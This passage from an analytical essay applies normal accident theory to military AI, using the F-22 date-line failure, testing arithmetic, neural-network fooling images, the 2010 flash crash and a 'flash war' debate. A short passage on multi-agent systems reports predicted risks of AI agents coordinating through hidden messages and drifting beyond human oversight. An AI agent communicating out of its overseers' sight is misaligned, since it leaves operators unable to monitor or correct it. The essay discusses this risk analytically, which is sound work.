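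Because disasters are scarce, estimating their risk from near misses would require knowing both how often near misses happen and how likely each was to escalate. The archives give only a minimum for their frequency, since militaries conceal some incidents and few Soviet records are public. There is hardly any evidence of how likely each was to escalate. Leveson and colleagues make the same point about Sagan's cases, which readers can interpret as showing either good luck or a well-defended system.

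Planned safeguards stopped some of these errors, which is evidence of robustness, while others seem to have ended by luck. In 1979 and 1980, independent sensors and a planned conference of duty officers worked as designed. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* found that in three of four later false alarms, the superpowers held back once satellites showed no sign of an attack. But during the Tampa alarm, the planned checks were out of action, and the alert ended because nothing exploded. In 1983 the satellite itself caused the error, and Petrov went against procedure. A handful of incidents remembered because they were frightening cannot establish a rule, but they fit Bracken's worry that planned safeguards are least dependable in a crisis, and the 1,500 false alarms that American commands handled safely all came in peacetime.

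## How AI adds interactions that designers cannot foresee

The computers behind the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 ran programs that people had written line by line. In the mid-2010s, three researchers used Perrow's theory to argue that the behavior of newer military software would be harder to foresee, especially when the software learns that behavior from data.

In *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie (2014) applied normal accident theory to nuclear weapons. He remarked that automating a control can hide a problem from the operators and leave them less able to correct a small failure before it becomes a large one. The paper is not about AI, but this remark applies directly to AI systems.

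In *Unintentional risks*, a set of slides for a meeting in April 2016, Borrie (2016) defined the subject as the risks that arise if autonomous weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intended, and asked whether anybody had systematically mapped them. Paul Scharre, at the Center for a New American Security, cited Borrie's talk that year. Both men took part in a UNIDIR expert meeting that April, and the discussion there contributed to UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, drew on this work to make a broader claim in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He thought it plausible that many AI applications would be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

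These works share contributors and sources, so their agreement is closer to one argument than to several independent ones. None of them reports an original experiment. They combine Perrow's theory with known properties of modern software and a few incidents, so the argument depends on how well the theory fits that software and those incidents.

### Routes to surprise

The simplest cause of unexpected software behavior is a mistake in the code. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those best rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA removed every error from the space shuttle's software, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines and teams of engineers to check them. Scharre thinks nobody could do this for a much larger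 program.

The number of errors is a poor predictor of accidents. Most errors never cause anything dangerous, and one wrong line of code that crashes one computer is a component failure. Errors matter to Perrow's theory because they are small faults that might one day combine to cause an accident.

Subsystems can also interact badly when each works as its designers intended. In June 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off, handing control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots had correctly worked out that they had lost their airspeed readings. They then misread what the aircraft was doing and put it into a stall. It crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre partly blames automation whose workings the crew could not see. Drawing on the example of autopilots, UNIDIR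 argues that automation usually creates a new human task, keeping track of the automation, although designers often add it as if it simply replaced an existing one.

A third source of surprise is the environment. Engineers test a system in the conditions they think of, but it also meets others in use. In war, an enemy looks for these untested conditions and creates some of them deliberately. A flaw that would appear once in ten million ordinary flights might appear on the first day of a war if the enemy has learned how to trigger it.

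The newest source of these interactions is the neural network. Developers train it on many examples rather than writing rules for it, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numerical settings until its answers are good. The network may work very well, but even the people who built it cannot tell from the settings how it reaches its answers. Scharre describes an experiment in which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that look to a person like television static or wavy lines. The network they tested generally recognized objects about as well as people do, yet it identified these images as particular animals and objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. People can usually guess where other people will make mistakes, but a human tester would have had no reason to try these images.

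### The F-22 at the date line

Scharre's example of a surprise from the environment involves no learning software. In February 2007 a group of F-22 Raptors, then the US Air Force's newest fighter, left Hawaii for Okinawa on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. According to Time, the satellite navigation and communications began to malfunction about a third of the way through the 12-hour flight. The pilots tried to restart their systems but couldn't, so they followed their refueling tankers back to Hawaii.

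In a CNN interview two weeks later, excerpted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*, retired Air Force general Don Shepperd said the jets had lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications at once. He said they could have been in serious trouble in bad weather or if separated from the tankers. Engineers had a fix ready in about 48 hours.

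Accounts of this well-known Raptor incident differ. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports six aircraft, Scharre eight and FlightGlobal twelve. Scharre writes that all onboard computer systems shut down, but The Honolulu Advertiser reports that one pilot contacted the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in flight to work on the problem. Johnson's official account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), mentions only a software issue affecting navigation, and the Air Force would not confirm to FlightGlobal that the date line was the cause.

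Time reported that none of the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code covered the crossing, whereas Shepperd spoke of an error in a couple of lines. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* attributes the failure to the change in longitude, not the change of date. If that is right, the sign of the longitude may have caused the error. Programs often store western longitudes as negative numbers, so a jet crossing the date line goes from about −180 to +180. A program that subtracts one position from the next would calculate a change of about 360 degrees, equivalent to a trip around the world.

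Whatever the exact fault, it was a common-mode failure, which fits Perrow's theory. Functions that a pilot would think of as separate all stopped for one reason. But the date line has been on maps for well over a century, and a single simulated crossing would probably have exposed the problem. Scharre concedes that the line itself was foreseeable, but says the testers missed its effect on the software. The F-22 is therefore a better example of a condition that nobody thought to test than of a system too complicated for anybody to check.

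The flight also had a lot of slack, because tankers were alongside, the weather was good, and the engineers could be reached. Tom Bergeson, an Air Force colonel, told reporters afterwards that the real test comes only when you fly the aircraft and do something with it. He was right in this case, and the Air Force was lucky that the test came in peacetime.

### Why testing cannot close the gap

Suppose that a weapon's behavior depends on 30 conditions, each with two possible values, such as rain or no rain, satellite navigation jammed or not, and friendly aircraft nearby or not. There are about 1.07 billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. With ten more conditions, it would take about 35,000 years. Real conditions create even more combinations, because rain and jamming vary in degree. In a 2015 report that Scharre quotes, the US Air Force's chief scientist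 also concluded that autonomous software has too many possible states, and combinations of states, for anyone to test each one.

Most faults don't need 30 conditions to line up, so this arithmetic proves less than it seems to. Thirty on/off conditions form 435 pairs, each with four possible settings, for a total of 1,740 cases. A single test covers one setting of every pair at once, so eight well-chosen tests can cover all 1,740. A few tests can therefore find a fault that depends on one or two known conditions, however large the total number of combinations.

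Testing misses two kinds of fault. One appears only when many conditions coincide, as in the Tampa false alarm of 1962. The other depends on a condition missing from the list of conditions to test, as the International Date Line was. Spending more on tests helps catch only the first kind.

Neural networks make it hard to list the conditions that need testing. The conditions that affect an image-recognition network are patterns among thousands of pixels, and most of those patterns have no name. For example, nobody would have planned a test for wavy lines that the network classifies as a starfish.

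Engineers can instead test at random and rely on statistics. If a system gets through 1,000 independent trials without failing, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure. By 2016, Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometers on real roads, and the company said they needed considerably more testing. UNIDIR finds it hard to imagine comparable testing for weapons. The statistics also hold only if the trials resemble the conditions of use, and an army cannot run trials under the conditions of a future war, in which the enemy will adapt.

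The other alternative is mathematical proof. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that nobody could produce formal proofs of how machine learning systems behave. That claim is now too strong, since researchers can prove some narrow properties, such as that small changes to a particular image will not change a network's answer. But a proof only shows that a program meets its written specification, and nobody knows how to specify "ambulance" in terms of pixels. Software can also meet its specification and still fail, as the Mars Polar Lander's did when it shut the engines off too early.

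### Unpredictable, or unverified?

Complex AI systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, and Scharre calls it a common misunderstanding to think of them as simply unpredictable. But people have no way to verify the systems' behavior in *all* conditions, so they do not know where the safe region ends.

Other writers are less careful. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, warn that even the most advanced AI tools "can unpredictably fail". UNIDIR goes further, asking in its conclusion who would be accountable for armed machines that are "inherently unpredictable".

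The difference matters in practice. If a weapon were unpredictable everywhere, no amount of testing would justify using it anywhere. On Scharre's version, a commander could reasonably use it in a narrow setting that resembles the tests, such as against warships in open sea with no civilian traffic, and should distrust it increasingly as conditions move away from that. (Scharre makes a similar point about simple autonomous weapons, whose risks may be manageable if operators confine them to limited, controlled settings.)

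UNIDIR supports its stronger wording partly by saying that machine learning systems are stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in them. This is weak support, because random processes can still be predictable overall, as dice are over many rolls. Many trained networks also give the same answer every time they receive the same input. They surprise people because nobody knew what that answer would be until somebody tried the input.

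Scharre's claim is the better supported of the two, but it is not especially reassuring. Operators would soon stop trusting a system that failed at random, but they learn to trust one that works a thousand times in familiar conditions, and may then use it in unfamiliar ones without noticing the change. "Most conditions" is also an unreliable standard in war, because the enemy helps to choose the conditions.

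### An opaque model is not yet a complex system

The argument so far is that AI systems are hard to check. Perrow's argument was more specifically about how parts affect one another. Maas connects the two by defining complex systems as those with many interlocking parts, "black-boxed" processing units or hidden interactions. Because any one of these is enough, a single neural network can qualify as complex.

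Perrow's list of the sources of interactive complexity includes processes that nobody fully understands, which partly supports Maas. Still, designers can know exactly what a part is connected to without understanding the part itself.

A weapon that uses a camera and a neural network to identify vehicles might label a bus as a tank and fire on it. Perhaps nobody will be able to explain why the network got that bus wrong, but any engineer could have foreseen, before the weapon left the factory, that a wrong label would lead to a wrong target. This is a component failure accident, like the blocked coolant at the Fermi reactor, even though a neural network is an unusual component. The remedies are ordinary too: a better network, a second kind of sensor, or a person who checks. UNIDIR tells a possibly apocryphal story of another single-component failure, in which a network meant to recognize tanks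 had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

A defender of Maas could reply that the millions of settings in a neural network affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can see, which meets the letter of the definition of interactive complexity. But a system accident is an interaction of several *failures*, and no single setting has a function of its own that could fail. If settings count as parts, every use of a neural network is interactively complex, even a spam filter, and the term no longer separates dangerous systems from harmless ones.

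The whole system becomes interactively complex because of how people connect the network to everything else. If the same network both picks out targets and checks that they are not friendly, one odd image can make the weapon and its safeguard fail together. If a network's rankings of suspicious sites also determine where surveillance drones fly, the drones will gather more material on the sites that already rank high, and analysts may take the growing files as confirmation. Neither accident depends on the network being hard to understand, because a rulebook that anyone could read would lead to the same accidents if it made the same mistakes.

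A program that acts on ordinary language, such as reports, emails and chat messages, adds a further difficulty because engineers cannot list everything it might receive. They can make such a list when two computers exchange messages with fixed fields, as NORAD's engineers could have done before 1980. With ordinary language, a sentence written in one office for one purpose can change what happens in another, through a connection that no system diagram shows. Of the ways AI might add interactions, this looks closest to what Perrow had in mind.

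Some writing on AI also uses terms from normal-accident theory imprecisely. UNIDIR says that machine learning systems tend to be tightly coupled because many of them consist of one largely opaque network. But tight coupling means having little slack, and an opaque network that sorts photographs overnight has plenty. Maas says that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures because it can be unclear whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. That is a problem of diagnosis, and the origin of a common-mode failure may be obvious.

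Maas identifies one way that opacity strengthens Perrow's case. People may not know what a near miss looks like in an opaque system, so they have less to learn from. A network can produce the same output whether it chose the right target easily or almost chose the wrong one. If people miss these close calls, the odds of an accident fall more slowly than they would with a machine whose close calls are visible.

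There is something to be said on the other side, though. Engineers who have recorded a network's inputs can often run the same episode again thousands of times with small changes, which nobody could do with the reactor at Three Mile Island. And once they find a fault in software, they can correct it in every copy, as Lockheed Martin did within days. (The same uniformity means that every copy has the fault until then.)

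### Cascades between AI agents

Open-ended messages become a much larger problem when AI agents are connected to one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for the Australian government, considers networks of agents built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on text. Each agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. When several agents work together, each one's observations include the output of the others. The designers choose which agents can send messages to which others, but not what the messages contain.

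Reid and colleagues sort networks of AI agents by who can control them. One organization may run every agent, several organizations may share a platform with agreed rules, or agents may interact with unfamiliar agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. At each successive stage, an organization has less power to fix failures, because they can come from interactions that its own controls do not cover.

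The scheme was not devised for war, but it applies easily to it. A single military command could test all of its own agents together, and a coalition could do so if its members agreed to share theirs. Nobody can test agents against those of an enemy, who will keep them secret. Scharre made this point about competing programs in general, and it is probably the strongest reason to expect military AI to produce interactions that no designer foresaw. Even engineers who were careful and could understand any system would not have the necessary information before the fighting started.

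The standard observed case of such interactions comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program carried out in 20 minutes a very large sale that would normally have taken hours, and high-frequency trading programs reacted to it and to each other. The cause of the crash is still disputed. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders behind the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at the very least made things worse.

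Scharre and Maas reason by analogy from the 2010 flash crash to a "flash war", in which opposing military systems trigger each other. This is a prediction, and the trading programs of 2010 were much simpler than today's AI agents. The crash shows that automated systems can drive one another into a spiral, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents built on language models would do so.

Most of what Reid and colleagues describe is also prediction, or at least goes beyond the evidence. They warn of agents that coordinate through hidden messages, agents whose communication drifts until people can no longer follow it, and activity that outpaces human oversight. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how these networks fail. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that interactions between agents add to the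 risks of single ones. Military planners can take that finding as a reason to look for cascades, but they can't use it to estimate how often cascades will happen.

A chain of AI agents can fail through ordinary component failures, without any cascade. If ten agents each do their part correctly 98 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain gets everything right only about 82 percent of the time. In a cascade, one agent's error makes the next agent's error more likely. To detect a cascade, testers could plant a known mistake in one agent's output, count the errors further along the chain, and compare the count with runs where they planted nothing.

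This may matter soonest in military software that only advises, by sifting intelligence or proposing targets. UNIDIR pointed out in 2016 that such software could shape what commanders believe long before anything is launched, and that the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon would not cover it. For example, a headquarters might use one agent to summarize drone footage, a second to combine the summary with intercepted messages, and a third to draft a list of targets. If the first agent mistakes a wedding convoy for a military one, the second could interpret the intercepts in that light, and the third could cite both. The commander would then have three documents that agree because of the same mistake.

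If each agent independently had a 1-in-100 chance of making that mistake, all three would make it together once in a million cases. If the second and third agents repeat the first agent's mistake, the chance is 1 in 100, ten thousand times higher. The bomber over Thule created the same risk of linked failures.

This example is invented, and a headquarters, unlike a missile in flight, has people who can review the software's output before acting on it. Maas exempts some AI systems from his argument because slow human institutions stand between the software's output and any irreversible act. His example is courts that use software to help decide prison sentences, where officials have time to notice that something is wrong. Staff officers with a day to plan a strike could go back to the original footage and see the flowers on the cars, but with only two minutes they would probably have to rely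 on the three documents.

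## How speed and autonomy remove the time to correct an error

Staff officers have slack when they have a day to plan a strike, but almost none when they have two minutes. Scharre similarly argues that people control an autonomous system partly by predicting what it will do and partly by correcting it when they predicted wrongly. Nobody can test a complex weapon in every condition it might meet, so some predictions will fail, and much then depends on how quickly somebody can step in.

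Scharre sorts autonomous systems by when a person can intervene. A semi-autonomous system does one task and waits for approval before the next. A supervised system keeps going unless someone stops it. A fully autonomous system works where nobody can watch it or intervene in time. Supervision may provide little control in practice. For example, a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver only the illusion of control when a self-driving car is in dense highway traffic.

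The error to worry about with weapons is an **unintended engagement**, a use of force against people or objects that the human operators did not intend to attack. A single weapon can make this error, a whole fleet can make it at once, or two opposing forces can react to each other's errors. Each of these cases is harder for people to stop than the one before.

### Four weapons with the same fault

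Scharre compares four weapons for destroying enemy radars. He supposes that all four use the same sensor and recognition software, and that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The American HARM missile homes in on radar signals. It flies for about four and a half minutes and has little ability to search for targets, so the pilot has to fire it at a radar whose position is known or strongly suspected. Faulty software can make it hit the wrong object only if that object is within the missile's narrow field of view during those few minutes. If that happens, the pilot can stop firing HARMs.

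The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a radar, then dives into it. It can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long as a HARM, and its operators need only a rough idea of where the radars are. Like the HARM, it can hit only one target, but it has far more time and space to find a wrong one, and its operators may not be able to call it back.

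The other two weapons, hypothetical when Scharre wrote in 2016, are drones that would search like a Harpy, fire HARM-like missiles and fly home. One would send details of each target to a person and wait for approval before attacking, while the other would attack without approval.

| | What a person approves | Time in the air | Wrong targets one weapon could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HARM** | One radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
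| **Harpy** | An area | Over 2.5 hours | One |
| **Drone that asks** | Each target | Many hours | One per approval |
| **Drone that doesn't ask** | An area | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

All four could carry the same warhead, but they differ in how long the faulty software can search for something to attack and how many times it can act before a person can intervene again.

A pilot firing a HARM can consider whether the target radar is next to a hospital, while someone launching a Harpy can consider only whether attacking radars in that area is generally acceptable.

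Nobody would launch a Harpy without having decided to use force, because it can't come back. But a government might send a drone that can return to patrol a tense border before deciding to fight. If the drone finds a genuine enemy radar and destroys it, it may start a war. Scharre counts this as an unintended engagement too, and better recognition software would not prevent it, because the drone identified its target correctly.

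The comparison is a thought experiment that holds the software's error rate fixed to isolate the effect of other differences. Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon could in practice fail less often than one under human control, but his argument is about how much damage each failure could do.

### How much damage before somebody stops it?

Scharre calls this quantity damage potential. It depends on the weapon's armament and the kind of target, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to correct it. He gives no equation, but a rough one shows how some of these combine:

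*wrong shots = units × the lesser of magazine size and (firing rate × time to correction)*

Suppose a fault makes 50 armed drones start attacking the wrong targets at the same moment. Each drone carries 8 rounds and fires twice a minute. If somebody stops them after one minute, they will have fired 100 wrong shots. If it takes five minutes, they will have fired all 400 of their rounds, because each drone runs out after four minutes.

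The drones run out of ammunition after four minutes. Within that time, stopping them a minute sooner prevents 100 wrong shots, but an operator who needs five minutes prevents none. If the drones fired ten times as fast, they would run out in 24 seconds, probably before a supervisor had understood what was happening. A smaller magazine would help however slow the supervisor was. With 2 rounds each, the drones could fire at most 100 wrong shots in total.

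These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves a lot out. It counts shots instead of deaths and assumes every drone always has another wrong target within reach.

The time to correction is also longer than a person's reaction time, because somebody has to notice the problem, decide what to do and get a command through to the weapon. On Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded, but they and the ground controllers still needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings. In that time, the drones in the example would have emptied their magazines four times.

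A crew can often switch off a weapon without knowing what is wrong with it, which is an advantage over spacecraft and reactors. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, could not switch off the heat in the core. But switching off a ship's missile defenses during an attack leaves the ship exposed, so a captain who suspects a fault may reasonably hesitate. Some weapons will also be out of radio contact. Scharre credits Borrie with observing that a weapon that no longer responds to commands can disrupt operations without firing a shot, because everyone has to keep clear of it, as they would of a minefield.

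### The same mistake in every copy

The 400 wrong shots depended on all 50 drones failing together, which 50 soldiers would be unlikely to do. Scharre argues that people reach different conclusions in the same situation, so even a terrible human mistake rarely recurs across a battlefield. Copies of a program lack this variety, so if one will mistake a certain kind of bus for a tank, all the others will too.

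Identical software need not cause more harm on average. Suppose each of the 50 drones has a 1-in-1,000 chance per mission of a fault that makes it fire all 8 rounds at the wrong targets. If the faults are independent, some drone will fail on about one mission in 20, almost always alone. If all the drones share one flaw with the same odds, all 50 will fail together on about one mission in 1,000. In both cases, the fleet would fire an average of 400 wrong shots over 1,000 missions.

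The first fleet would spread those shots over about 50 small accidents, and somebody would investigate after two or three of them. The second would fire them all on one day, possibly after years of perfect service. The owners of the identical fleet would therefore have much less chance to learn, and the claim that accidents are inevitable depends on people failing to learn fast enough.

Shared software also undermines redundancy. If a commander sends five drones to confirm a target and all five run the same recognition program, their agreement may add very little. This is a common-mode failure, and Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant had 13 backup generators in low-lying areas behind 30-foot flood walls. In 2011 an earthquake cut off power from the grid, and then a tsunami more than 40 feet high knocked out 12 of the generators.

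One objection to this argument is that identical software behaves identically only when it gets similar input. Fifty drones over fifty different valleys will get different input, so a flaw triggered in one valley may not appear in the others. For the whole fleet to fail at once, something has to affect every drone, as crossing the date line affected every F-22 on the flight to Okinawa. A bad software update or an enemy could do this. An enemy who discovers that a certain pattern of paint or radio signal confuses one drone has good reason to keep this secret until the whole fleet is in the air.

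People also vary less than Scharre suggests. Operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, in different states, cut back the same kind of pumps because they had learned the same rule. Training, doctrine or a shared false report can lead many people to make the same mistake. Still, some people ignore their training, as Petrov ignored procedure, and a program can't do that unless someone has designed it to. Requiring human approval in a fleet of identical systems therefore restores some variety, as long as the approvers judge for themselves.

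### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The stock market crash of 2010 shows what can happen when automated systems belong to competitors instead of a fleet under one commander. It is also unusually well documented.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the timeline from the official report by the US stock and futures regulators. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already unsettled, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company left the selling to a program that aimed to supply 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

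High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy. They make money by passing contracts on quickly and don't want to hold many. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the traders who acted as middlemen never exceeded about 6,000 contracts. This figure is a fair measure of the market's slack, and the fund was selling more than twelve times as many.

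The fast traders soon began selling to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The official report called this a "hot potato" effect. The fund's program could not distinguish this volume from real demand. Because it aimed to sell 9 percent of trading volume, those 27,000 contracts alone would have led it to sell about 2,400 more.

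By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of that morning's level. The exchange's computers then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

The disruption had already reached individual shares. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, report that the price of the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. The broad market fell 5 or 6 percent in four and a half minutes. (The commonly cited drop of nearly 10 percent is measured from the morning's opening price.) By about 3:08 most prices were close to their earlier levels.

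Nautilus compared modern markets to a nuclear power plant because of their interactive complexity, and the coupling was obviously tight. But it is hard to find the failures that Perrow's strict definition requires. The fund's program sold as its users had instructed, even if those instructions were unwise. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Like the missile test at Vandenberg, the crash looks like an accident caused mostly by things working normally.

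### Sixteen years of argument about the cause

The official report blamed the large sale in an unsettled market. Chilton (2010), one of the futures regulator's own commissioners, stressed in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Many people criticized the official explanation, and the Chicago exchange contested it (Fortune, 2016).

Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom US prosecutors charged in 2015, had traded the same contract. He pleaded guilty the following year, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* describes what he admitted. Over about five years, he had used an automated program and other techniques to place thousands of orders that he never meant to carry out. These orders created a false impression of supply or demand, other traders reacted, and he made at least $12.8 million. He did not admit to causing the crash. When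 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the 2010 flash crash. They examined every order for the futures contract, timed to the millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. Their data fitted the regulators' explanation. This support is useful because the regulators' account is not independent of the one by Kirilenko and colleagues. The regulators had drawn partly on an early version of that paper, and all four researchers had worked for the futures regulator as employees or contractors.

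The cause of the recovery is also disputed. Accounts of the crash usually credit the five-second halt, but Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades had been reaching the market later and later during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and don't rule out that both events were necessary. Some proposals for military circuit breakers therefore rely on a disputed point when they cite the halt as proof that automatic pauses stop a spiral.

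An accidental clash between two armies would probably be even harder to explain, because each government would have only its own records and little reason to believe the other's. In the trading case, the exchange had a complete record of orders, and the regulators had legal powers and years to investigate. Aldrich and colleagues still could not see the trading programs, and they warned that any claim about the cause needs serious disclaimers.

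### From flash crash to flash war

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, among others, compares the crash to a "flash war" between automated forces.

The analogy between a flash crash in the stock market and a "flash war" is loose. The market crashed partly because buyers withdrew while funds were trying to sell, but the danger of war falls when both armies withdraw. A price can also recover after falling to a cent, and the exchanges canceled many of the strangest trades, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. A bomber that needs six hours to arrive leaves six hours for a telephone call, however fast the computer that sent it. A flash war is therefore most plausible where weapons need almost no travel time, as in cyberattacks or between ships and drones already within range of each other.

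The analogy does capture the problem of separate ownership. Each side in a confrontation owns half of the system, so neither can test the whole or shut it down. Each also has good reason to keep its programs secret, because an enemy who can predict a program can trick it. Sarao committed a crime when he made money by provoking predictable reactions from other traders, but deceiving the enemy is an ordinary part of war.

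Testing half of a system may not be enough to show that the whole is safe. Suppose side A's forces answer each hostile act with 0.9 hostile acts on average, and side B's forces answer each with 1.3. When A tests its software against a copy of itself, each round of action and reply multiplies the number of hostile acts by 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The fighting dies out, and A concludes that its software is safe. Against B, the multiplier is 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17, so after 20 rounds the number of hostile acts has grown to about 23 times its original level.

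If a round takes ten seconds, those 20 rounds last 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If officers have to approve each reply and a round takes ten minutes, the same 20 rounds last 3 hours and 20 minutes. Whether the exchange grows depends only on the two ratios, but its speed determines whether anybody has time to notice the growth and order their forces to hold back.

Real forces run out of ammunition and don't reply in fixed proportions. The model is also a bit unfair to B, whose own tests would have shown an even faster spiral. But B might have accepted that, hoping a reputation for hitting back hard would deter enemies.

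In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, but that states were in a security dilemma, in which one state makes itself safer in a way that makes others less safe. This gives governments a reason to build forces that react this fast, because if one side automates to react sooner, the other has to automate to keep up. Robert Work, when he was the Pentagon's second-in-command, asked how the United States should respond to rivals whose machines decided faster, even if they decided badly. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions.

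Such a war would be easier to start and harder to end. A president might agree to a ceasefire while forces in the field were still responding to the situation a few minutes earlier. Financial regulators could impose circuit breakers on every trader after 2010, but no authority has that power over two states at war, so the states would have to agree on any common pause themselves.

Competition can also cut short the time for testing, long before any fighting. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Osprey was not an AI system, and the crash was not a normal accident, because the engineers knew about the hazard. But it shows that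 a military in a hurry may skip even the tests it knows it needs.

### Do wars start by accident?

The idea of a flash war assumes that a clash nobody ordered can escalate into an unwanted war. A serious historical objection is that this has hardly ever happened.

In a 1995 article subtitled *Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. A preemptive war is one that a state starts because it expects an attack at any moment. If fear of an imminent attack so rarely leads to war, a false alarm should rarely do so either. But preemption is a deliberate choice by a government, so Reiter's count bears only indirectly on wars that begin with an unauthorized shot or a faulty machine. Preemptive wars can also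 be catastrophic even though they are rare, as the First World War was.

CNAS (2024), the think tank that published Scharre's report on autonomous weapons, objected more directly that few conflicts have broken out without leaders' authorization and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American leaders decided not to retaliate after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane.

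In *Do Accidental Wars Happen?* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Szarejko examined the Black Hawk War, the Cayuse War and the Hualapai War, three nineteenth-century wars between the United States and Native American nations. Scholars of war often ignore this part of American history. He concluded that wars can start by accident, and that scholars should be less sure that they don't. In *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age*, Szarejko and Arquilla (2021) trace several such conflicts to good-faith errors and unauthorized violence.

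Three cases are enough to refute the claim that accidental war is impossible. They are weak evidence of how common it is, since Szarejko looked for wars that would show it could happen. The setting was also very different from a standoff between nuclear powers, where both governments know that a war could destroy them. A weaker objection therefore still holds, which is that accidents have rarely or never been enough to start a war between great powers.

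The best reply is to accept this record and explain it. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that none of the smaller wars of the Cold War turned into a war between the superpowers because they were managed carefully, sometimes with barely any margin, and not because the risk was low. That management depended on communication between the two sides, hours in which to decide, patrons' freedom to restrain the forces they backed, and a shared understanding of what might lead to nuclear war. They expect AI to shorten the time for decisions and erode patrons' freedom to restrain those forces.

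If they are right, the historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from crises in which people had time to hold back. Like any series of trials, it is a poor guide to conditions it did not include. For example, the F-22's fault at the International Date Line did not appear until the aircraft first flew across it.

The reply also has weaknesses, since Kempkey and colleagues rely on history and judgment rather than measurements. They rate it only somewhat likely that this route will make a great-power war more probable, and they warn that their ratings cover the direction of a change, not its size. They add that AI might help leaders manage crises. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) likewise expect speed and autonomy to create new paths to escalation, but their main evidence comes from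 simulations in which language models played national leaders.

The danger depends largely on which decisions governments automate. A ship's defenses can shoot down an incoming missile automatically without committing anyone to a wider war, and navies have long accepted this because people are too slow to do it. Automatic retaliation, however, could escalate a conflict before leaders had time to decide against it. When a Soviet battery shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in October 1962, American leaders had time to discuss what to do and decided not to retaliate. A system with orders to destroy any battery that fired on an American aircraft would have struck within minutes, and the leaders would have met to discuss a Soviet response instead.

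## The human operator in the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

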